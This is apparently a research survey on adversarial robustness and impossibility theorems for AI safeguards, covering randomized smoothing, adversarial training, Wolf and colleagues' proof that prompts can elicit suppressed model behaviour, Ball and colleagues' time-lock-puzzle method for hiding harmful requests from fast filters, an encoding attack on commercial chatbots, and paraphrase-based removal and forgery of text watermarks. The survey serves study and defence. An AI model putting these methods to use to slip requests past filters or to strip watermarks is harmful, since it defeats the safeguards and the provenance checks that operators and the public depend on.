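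Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used noise differently. Their method turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. This noise is much larger than the attacks it is meant to withstand, so developers train f on noisy pictures to make sure it can still recognise them.

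Earlier papers had proposed similar voting schemes without a proof, and two others had proved weaker guarantees. Cohen and colleagues proved the best guarantee that the votes alone can support. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter g's answer. Length here is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the pixel values. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

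Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that f labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and 10% "cat". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works by imagining the least helpful f that fits these votes. An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The worst possible f would make its "cat" errors exactly where the shift sends the most copies, which means everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this f, a shift of length d leaves "dog" with a share of

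Φ(1.28 − d/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. At d = 0.3 the share is still about 75%. It reaches 50% at d = 0.64, and only beyond that can "cat" win. Any other f that fits the votes does at least as well.

This argument holds whatever method the attacker uses. Earlier defences worked only if their randomness misled the attacker, so attackers defeated them by averaging over random draws. A smoothed classifier's answer is already an average, so even an attacker who computes it perfectly can't change it within the radius R.

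In practice, nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, allowing at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each certificate took 110 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the network classifies all 100,000 the same way, the largest radius that can be certified at this confidence is about 4σ.

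Adding more noise makes it possible to certify answers against larger changes, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. In 2019, one version of the ImageNet classifier had 67% ordinary accuracy and certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, while a version with four times as much noise had 44% ordinary accuracy and certified 12% at a radius of 3. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers later certified larger radii by training the underlying classifier on adversarial examples, but the conflict between accuracy and robustness remained.

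### What the recovered ideas had in common

How badly a defence broke didn't show whether the idea behind it could be made to work. One-step training from the original picture scored 0% under a strong attack, and so did random resizing and padding. But one-step training failed because it approximated the inner problem badly, and better approximations were available. Random resizing had made gradients hard to compute, so it gave no protection once attackers could compute them.

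Both recovered ideas were also meant to cover every attack within the limit. The min–max objective is defined by the worst allowed change, so a developer who finds a stronger attack can train against it. The smoothing theorem covers all changes shorter than R, including ones nobody has thought of. A defence that only disrupts known attacks gives its developer no such target.

Multi-step training made networks more robust but lowered ordinary accuracy and took far longer, and smoothing requires many runs of the network for every answer. "Ensemble everything everywhere" had seemed to offer robustness with only a single run per picture. Zhang and colleagues note that it would have been a fourth successful approach, alongside adversarial training, randomised smoothing and other methods of certification. It mostly combined ideas that had already failed, and it failed too. Needing little computation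 is a reason to doubt a defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence fails. Wong and colleagues trained a classifier to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, when the original multi-step code needed more than 80 hours on the same hardware. Much of that speedup came from general shortcuts, which also cut multi-step training to 17 minutes.

Defences rarely recover after an early version is broken. Zhang and colleagues say that stronger attacks later broke almost all of the defences in this field. They still think failed ideas are worth revisiting, but want strong evidence from anyone who claims to have revived one. After a break, the idea will still most likely fail, but the odds improve if someone can identify what went wrong, fix it, and show that the fix survives attacks designed against it.

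### How robust the best classifiers are now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, the same standard suite that gave misleading results for "Ensemble everything everywhere". Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. In July 2026, the leading models stood as follows:

| Pictures and limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
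|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by nearly 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, although the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The last column overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of the same design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

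AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defence, so these figures could be too high. *RobustBench* therefore invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks. On its leaderboard, other evaluations lowered the robust accuracy of two high-ranking CIFAR-100 models only from 41.91% to 41.80% and from 38.83% to 38.77%. The robust accuracy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" fell far more under adaptive attacks.

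Classifiers should be compared with human accuracy rather than a perfect score, because some attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best classifier. From the answers, the researchers estimate that people would get about 90% of all attacked pictures right, and that the other 10% have changed so much that the original label no longer fits. The study was small, but it supports Fort's complaint about the 8/255 limit with more than two examples. The best classifier is about 15 points below the estimated human score, compared with 25 points below a perfect score.

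Scaling up current methods looks like an impractical way to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. A better training method could change that estimate, just as multi-step training changed earlier expectations.

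### Attacks outside the limit

All of these figures depend on how the threat model measures a change. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Changing every one of them by 8/255 gives a total length of

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74,

which is far beyond the certified radius of 0.64 in the example above. That certificate covers every possible per-pixel change only up to about 3/255. On the other hand, it covers a change of 160/255 to a single number, which the 8/255 limit forbids. A classifier can therefore do well under one limit without being safe under the other.

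Adversarial training has the same difficulty. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that limit. The classifier remained considerably resistant to changes measured by total length, but Athalye and colleagues warn that training against per-pixel changes alone gives only limited protection under other measures. *Auto-ART* recommends testing under several measures, because a good score on one can hide failures on another.

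Some attackers ignore such limits. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that add a conspicuous patch to part of a picture, and others that replace the picture with an artificial one that people would label correctly but the classifier mislabels. Attackers can also alter the physical object before a camera photographs it, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign to make a car misread it. None of these attacks contradicts the smoothing theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against them.

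The certificate protects against wrong labels, but an attacker who only needs the classifier to stop working can succeed without leaving the certified radius R. In everyday use, a smoothed classifier takes far fewer votes than it needs for a certificate, and it declines to answer if the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly shorter than R can bring the top two labels almost level, so that the classifier frequently gives no answer. To prevent this, they suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead.

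## Proofs that robust classifiers or language models are impossible

A theorem could establish that a safety goal is unattainable, which attacks alone can't do, because a proof can cover safeguards that nobody has built yet. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, and real images, models and filters may not satisfy them.

### Concentration of measure

The best-known proofs about image classifiers rely on *concentration of measure*, a fact about spaces with many dimensions. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the straight-line distance from the equator to the 1% of the surface nearest the north pole is about 1.27.

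We can do the same to a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so the squares average 1/500, and a random point typically lies only 1/√500, or about 0.045, above or below the equator. These heights almost exactly follow a normal distribution, so the top 1% begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. Nearly every point on the sphere is therefore very close to the paint, even though two random points are about 1.41 apart.

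Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an invented task. A classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both with the same centre. The paint stands for the points on the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong. If it gets a share p of them right in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

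Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

The crucial step is an isoperimetric inequality. Of all regions that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap around a pole is farthest from the other points on average. Errors arranged in any other way are even closer to the other points, so the bound applies to every classifier.

The researchers trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it by moving points along the inner sphere, which never changes the right answer, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points.

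The bound doesn't constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. When Gilmer and colleagues gave a simpler network unlimited training data, it separated the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that is nearly perfect even under attack and needs only a modest amount of data. The method uses the distances between points. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while a point on the inner sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the outer one. A new point that is about 1.41 from many training points is therefore almost certainly on the inner sphere.

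So the theorem implies that a classifier can be robust on this task only if it makes extremely few ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues say that even if similar results held for real pictures, defence would be possible but would require better ordinary accuracy.

### From spheres to pictures

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for a space that contains real pictures. A picture made of n numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Choose a class, such as "dog", that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density that pictures of dogs reach anywhere in the cube, where pictures spread evenly would have a density of 1. Then a random picture of a dog is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a total length of ε, with a probability of at least

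1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier doesn't label "dog". This part fills at least half of the cube, and when the cube has many dimensions, almost every point in it is close to any region that large. If U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.97%. For comparison, the cube that contains CIFAR-10 pictures has a diagonal of about 55.

But U = 1 describes pictures in which every pixel is random, like television static. The guarantee weakens quickly as U grows, and at ε = 1 the theorem proves nothing once U exceeds about 3,400. If pictures of dogs were random except that each of their 3,072 numbers stayed within 99.7% of the full range, U would be about 10,000. These pictures might still be vulnerable, but the theorem couldn't prove it. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a class of real photographs is far more concentrated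 than the dog pictures in this example.

Shafahi and colleagues call their title question "ill-posed" because nobody knows U for real photographs. They argue that every classification task has some limit on robustness, but that the limit depends on the pictures, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. Their bound for the cube is also weak when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, as with the usual limit of 8/255.

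Shafahi and colleagues did show that pictures are not vulnerable merely because they have so many pixels, which is a popular explanation. If each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the picture's length as a vector. An enlarged digit with 3,136 pixels is therefore no easier to attack in principle than the original. Yet CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 numbers, were much easier to attack than these enlarged digits, even after adversarial training. They attribute the difference at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

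### How much of the vulnerability does geometry explain?

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how concentrated real image datasets are. They looked for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If a classifier made all its errors in that region, an attacker could cause errors only on images in the region or within ε of it. No classifier with the same ordinary error rate could be more robust than one whose errors all fall in the best such region.

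For handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the best region Mahloujifar and colleagues found implied an error rate of 8.3% under attack. The adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 10.7%, so geometry could explain most of its vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the best region implied 29%, but the adversarially trained classifier had an error rate of 53%. The search may have missed a better region, in which case geometry explains even less. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the impossibility results "should not cause us to lose hope" of finding more robust classifiers.

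But their region is hypothetical, and nobody knows how to train a classifier that makes errors only there. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) point out that real classifiers tend to err on pictures that people also find ambiguous. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which several people had labelled each test picture, and searched only for regions with many ambiguous pictures. For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of at least 8%, this restriction lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best classifier at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

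The leading classifier on RobustBench now has 75% robust accuracy and an ordinary error rate of about 6%. The nine points gained since 2021 came from better training, so geometry cannot explain that part of the earlier classifiers' shortfall. The 82% figure is not a proven ceiling, because it comes from an incomplete search and doesn't apply to classifiers with fewer ordinary errors.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

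The bound of Gilmer and colleagues does not apply to a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such bounds from ones that hold for every classifier, even a perfectly accurate one. The classifier-independent bounds apply only when classes are so close together that an attacker can make inputs from one look like inputs from another.

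Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in which this closeness makes accuracy and robustness conflict. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, along with one strong feature and thousands of weak ones. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and small changes can't reverse it. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its average across inputs is slightly above zero for the label +1 and slightly below zero for −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A classifier that averages the weak features can be right almost every time, but an attacker can reverse their average by shifting each one slightly.

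Could a cleverer classifier combine the two? Consider an input labelled +1 whose strong feature is also +1. After the attack, its weak features point to −1. It now looks exactly like an ordinary input labelled −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A highly accurate classifier must label those ordinary inputs −1, so it also gets the attacked input wrong. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

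δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The proof assumes that the attacker can turn typical inputs of one class into typical inputs of the other. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that this result defines adversarial examples differently than they do. Tsipras and colleagues compare the classifier's output with the original input's label, whereas Mahloujifar and colleagues compare it with the correct label for the altered input. The two definitions agree whenever small changes can't alter the correct label.

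Yang and colleagues (2020) checked whether standard picture collections resemble the example. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while an attacker is usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.031. If pictures from different classes always differ by more than twice the attacker's limit, a classifier can give each picture the label of the nearest possible picture from any class. An attacker who stays within the limit can't bring a dog closer to the cats than to the dogs, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the observed loss of accuracy on training methods.

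Their argument proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to learn it from a limited number of pictures. A new picture of a dog may be far from every dog picture in the training set. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes how to turn an accurate classifier into a robust one when the classes are well separated, though the result protects against smaller changes than the best classifier could withstand. Some pictures also don't clearly belong to one class. Zhang and Evans found that about 400 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures appear to have the wrong label. The drop of about 8 points in ordinary accuracy from adversarial training is therefore consistent with robustness and accuracy not conflicting in principle.

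### Human vision as an existence proof

People recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 pictures and usually still recognise them after each pixel is changed by up to 8/255. If human vision is both accurate and robust, a proof that no system can be both must make an assumption that natural pictures don't satisfy.

People's robustness is hard to measure, partly because people also supply the labels. If an altered picture of a dog looked like a cat to everyone, researchers would say that it now showed a cat, not that everyone was wrong. Attackers also can't compute gradients for a human brain. Bartoldson and colleagues based their 90% estimate for people on pictures designed to fool a classifier, so the people faced only a static attack. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that pictures altered to fool several classifiers could also mislead people who saw them for only a fraction of a second.

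Human vision is therefore good evidence that classifiers can become more robust than they are now, but weak evidence that they can become perfectly robust. It also doesn't show that today's training methods can produce human-level robustness, since people don't learn to see from a few thousand labelled photographs of each kind of object.

### Prompts that bring out a suppressed behaviour

A proof about language models has to define bad behaviour before it can show that someone can elicit it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, assume that every sentence has a true score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then treat the model as a mixture of two writers, a badly behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

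P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

Safety training makes α, the bad writer's initial share, very small. But a prompt changes the shares, just as evidence changes probabilities under Bayes' rule. If the prompt consists of sentences that the bad writer is much more likely to produce, the model continues more and more like the bad writer. Let β be the average amount by which each such sentence raises the logarithm of the odds. Then there is a prompt that brings the model's average score within ε of the bad writer's, or lower, and its length in sentences is

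(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) = 20, the bad writer's share is about two in a billion, but five sentences are still enough if β = 5 and ε = 0.1.

Suppressing the behaviour is a weak defence because the length of the prompt needed to elicit it grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only log(1000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences, to the attacker's prompt. Generating 1,000 answers and letting a perfect judge choose the best one adds the same amount. A fixed instruction to behave well forces the attacker to write more, in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also force the attacker to write more.

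Anyone can divide a model's output into two parts, so treating it as a mixture assumes very little. The proof also makes two stronger assumptions. It assumes that the bad writer stays bad after every prompt, and that its sentences remain distinguishable from the good writer's however long the text gets. Training could undermine the second assumption. If a model learned that users sometimes send pages of hateful text and that it should then refuse, such text would no longer be evidence that the bad writer is producing the text.

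Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't isolate the part of the model that writes badly behaved text, so they trained a copy to express an undesirable attitude and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original began to adopt the attitude after roughly three sentences, close to what the formula predicted. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The attitudes they tested were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, so the experiment doesn't show that a similar prompt would get expert help with a weapon.

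The theorem leaves several defences open. It doesn't apply if α is zero, for instance because the developer has removed the ability. A model that has never learned a fact can't recall it for any prompt, although it may be able to work it out. Wolf and colleagues also suggest limiting the length of prompts. But their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack to succeed, and a shorter prompt might work too. With β = 5, a developer would have to reduce α to about e^(−500) to raise even that sufficient length to 100 sentences.

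Their proof also doesn't cover models with a separate filter. The prompts it constructs are sequences of sentences that openly display the bad behaviour, so a filter might easily detect them.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can fail too. For any program that writes harmless prompts with enough variety, there exist a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. The two programs' prompts are indistinguishable to any filter that runs much faster than the model.

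The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) modulo n,

which means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in sequence. Someone who knows the two prime factors of n has a shortcut. For example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. An outsider squares ten times and gets 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to its remainder on division by 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 at once. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to factor them.

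In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A program that writes harmless prompts needs random digits to choose between possible next words, so the attacker gives it the puzzle and the encrypted request as those digits. The result reads like any other harmless prompt. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

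Cryptographers widely accept that such puzzles exist, and companies do use filters much smaller than their models, because filtering would otherwise be expensive. The doubtful assumption concerns the model, which Ball and colleagues built specifically to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. They acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They proved that some models can't be protected by any fast filter on prompts. This rules out a universal filter for untrusted models, but it doesn't show that every model is impossible to protect this way. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore broader than the theorem.

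Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which looked contrived in theory have led to real attacks. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. This precedent is a reason to look for real models that behave like the constructed one, but it doesn't show that any exist.

Ball and colleagues also proved that a filter that reads the model's answers can fail even if it is slower than the model, but their proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the result and explains that the construction takes answers that were harmless by the original measure and counts them as harmful by a new one. This could describe a business plan whose damage nobody can foresee, but not a readable recipe for a weapon. Ball and colleagues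 agree that filtering answers is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

The main theorem does not apply if the developer gives the filter as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make sure the filter itself is safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. But a model that only has to recognise danger may be easier to make safe than one that has to answer everything. The theorem also does not rule out safeguards that use the model's internal workings, or training the model to refuse.

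### Theorems about wider classes of safeguards

Some safeguards, called wrappers, rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no wrapper removes every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts stay similar after rewriting. Roughly, if a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, continuity forces it to leave prompts on the edge of the safe region unchanged too. The proof does not apply to a filter that blocks prompts, because a filter can accept one prompt and reject a nearly identical one.

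*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) combines theoretical arguments with tests of several filters on current models. Giving the filters more computation lowered the rate of harmful output, but the rate levelled off above zero every time. This fits the view that filters with limited computation can't eliminate harm, although levelling off over the range of computation tested doesn't prove that a better filter would do the same.

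Other proofs concern whether anyone can verify that an AI system is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem (1953), under which no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For ordinary feed-forward networks, which always finish their calculation, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports Agarwal's weaker result that checking such a property over all inputs is possible but NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

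Neither result rules out proving that a particular program is safe, as the developers of seL4 did for a stated policy. A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, but it will then reject some safe programs, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) implies.

Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* makes an even stronger claim, describing a proof based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. But no prompt can break a guardrail that blocks every message, so any valid proof must assume that the system remains useful. Rando and colleagues mention the view that preventing jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than making classifiers robust. A classifier has to give the right answer to every altered picture, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour and can refuse doubtful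 requests. These theorems don't settle the practical question of how often it can refuse before people stop using it.

### What an attack adds to a theorem

An impossibility theorem states that every safeguard in a class fails if certain assumptions hold. A single successful attack is weak evidence that those assumptions hold, because a careless implementation could explain the attack equally well.

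An attack is much better evidence when it works the same way as the proof. The test on Llama 2 followed the theorem's construction and needed about as many sentences as the theorem predicted. For filters, Fairoze and colleagues (2025) obtained harmful answers from several commercial chatbots by encoding requests so that the chatbot could decode them but a small filter couldn't. Because those chatbots weren't built to obey hidden puzzles, the attack supports the proof's most doubtful assumption, that a real model will find and follow a request its filter can't read.

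The attack makes it plausible that the theorem describes real systems, and the theorem explains why replacing one small filter with another is unlikely to help, however its developers train it. But if the company gave its filter as much computation as its chatbot, the theorem would no longer apply, and somebody would have to attack the new filter to find out whether it is robust.

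## Watermarks: removal attacks, an impossibility proof and what survives

In 2023, researchers proved an impossibility theorem about watermarks and turned the proof into an attack that removed every watermark they tested. In 2026, European law began to require AI companies to mark their systems' output. The theorem does not make the law impossible to follow, because it rules out a much stronger kind of watermark than the law requires.

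### How a green list marks text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme with green and red words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The watermark works as follows:

1. A function, which the developer can keep secret, turns the previous token into a starting value for a random number generator.
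2. The generator picks a share γ of the vocabulary as the green list for this position. The remaining tokens are red.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, and the model then draws its next token as usual.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by e², or about 7.4. If the choice was evenly split between one green and one red token, the green one now has an 88% chance. But "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama". If "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99.9%, the green tokens together rise only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The text therefore still makes sense, but its predictable parts carry hardly any watermark.

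The detector doesn't need the model. It reconstructs the green list for each position and counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists should hit a green token a share γ of the time. The score

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text if z is above 4, which should happen by chance to about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. In their test with γ = 0.5 and 200 tokens, the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts. Most of those it missed were predictable, often passages that the model had memorised from human writing.

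An attacker who rewrites a marked text replaces some green tokens with red ones. Here are three invented cases with γ = 0.5:

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 200 | 140 (70%) | 5.7 |
| After rewriting | 200 | 110 (55%) | 1.4 |
| A longer text after the same rewriting | 2,000 | 1,100 (55%) | 4.5 |

The rewriting is equally thorough in the last two rows, but only the short text escapes. A removal that someone demonstrates on short texts therefore need not work on long ones. If rewriting leaves a share γ(1 + ε) of green tokens, the length at which the detector can expect to reach a score of z is

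T = z²(1 − γ)/(γε²).

When 55% of the tokens are green, ε is 0.1 and the detector needs 1,600 tokens to reach z = 4. At 51% it needs 40,000 tokens, and at exactly 50% it can't reach z = 4 with text of any length.

The formula can also understate the chance of a false alarm. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score is an approximation and produces more false alarms than expected. Repetition can cause them too. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person writing his biography will use that green token many times, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once.

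### Rewriting short and long texts

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) attacked the green-list watermark by having another language model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens repeatedly, up to five times. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, its detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters scored 77% of the paraphrased passages highly for preserving the content.

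Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) followed up with *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, in which they had GPT-3.5 or a specialised paraphrasing model rewrite marked texts once. The detector's AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the honeypots case, with 0.5 for guessing) stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. They also asked volunteers to rewrite marked texts to remove the mark. On average the detector still found it after reading about 800 tokens, even with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The mark survived because people and models reuse phrases from the text they are rewriting.

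These results are compatible, since five rounds of paraphrasing on a short passage make the watermark harder to detect than one round on a longer text does. Predicting whether five rounds would remove the watermark from a long report requires knowing what share of green tokens remains after the fifth, which can't be inferred from a detection rate at 300 tokens.

Sadasivan and colleagues also forged the watermark. They estimated the green lists by querying the watermarked model a million times and counting which words tended to follow each of 181 common English words. A person could then write text that the detector attributed to the model. This attack relies on the green list depending only on the preceding token. The follow-up by Kirchenbauer and colleagues describes a version that uses a window of four tokens, which makes the lists much harder to work out by brute force. The forgery is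 therefore a reason to choose a longer window, but weaker evidence against green lists in general.

### Detecting AI text without a watermark

A detector of unmarked AI text has to rely on differences between how people and models write. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on every such detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if people and the model write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text.

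The texts that a detector flags form such a set. So if it flags a share FPR of human texts, it can flag at most FPR + TV of machine texts. A graph of the machine texts flagged against the human texts flagged, for every possible threshold, has an area under the curve equal to the AUROC. The limit of FPR + TV leaves a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV above the curve, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

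If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human text is 0.1, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.595. For a detector to catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human texts, TV must be at least 0.89.

The bound holds for any two sources, so the dispute is about how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it will shrink as models improve, and found that larger GPT-2 models came closer to human web text than smaller ones. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which hides most differences in wording. The trend also may not carry over to chatbots, because developers train them to answer in a particular manner, while GPT-2, which dates from 2019, only continues text. The bound does not rule out detecting watermarks in unaltered text, because a watermark deliberately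 makes machine text different. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can then be close to 1.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but object that a detector can often examine more than one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Suppose a clue appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human ones, so that its TV is 0.1. With one post the AUROC is 0.55, but a detector that counts the clue over 100 posts reaches about 0.92, and over 400 posts more than 0.99. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that TV between collections of independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless people and the model write identically. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

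A teacher with a single essay can't use this result, because the essay is one text and its sentences aren't independent of each other. The proof also assumes the best possible detector, which has the exact probability that people or the model would write any given text, and no real detector has this information. Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict, because the bound limits what anyone can conclude from one text and the reply concerns what becomes possible with many.

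Paraphrasing has become a less reliable way to evade these detectors, at least when the attacker doesn't adapt it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors and applied the attacks to human texts as well as machine texts. A standard paraphrasing model raised the AUROC of five detectors, apparently because it left its own recognisable traces. But detectors in use have a fixed threshold, and with the threshold fixed, all nine caught fewer machine texts. Binoculars' AUROC rose by 0.081, for example, while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. No single attack harmed all nine detectors. The most damaging attacks were crude, such as inserting invisible characters, which cut one detector's detection rate to zero. A developer could presumably strip out such characters first, so that result is weak evidence about the underlying method.

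Adaptive paraphrasing, in which a trained detector guides the rewriting, evades detection better than ordinary paraphrasing. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), it lowered the detection rates of all eight detectors tested, including watermark detectors. Ordinary paraphrasing had made one of the eight, RADAR, better at catching the text, but the guided version made it significantly worse. Guidance from one detector also worked against the others, which suggests that they rely on similar features of the text.

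### The proof in "Watermarks in the Sand"

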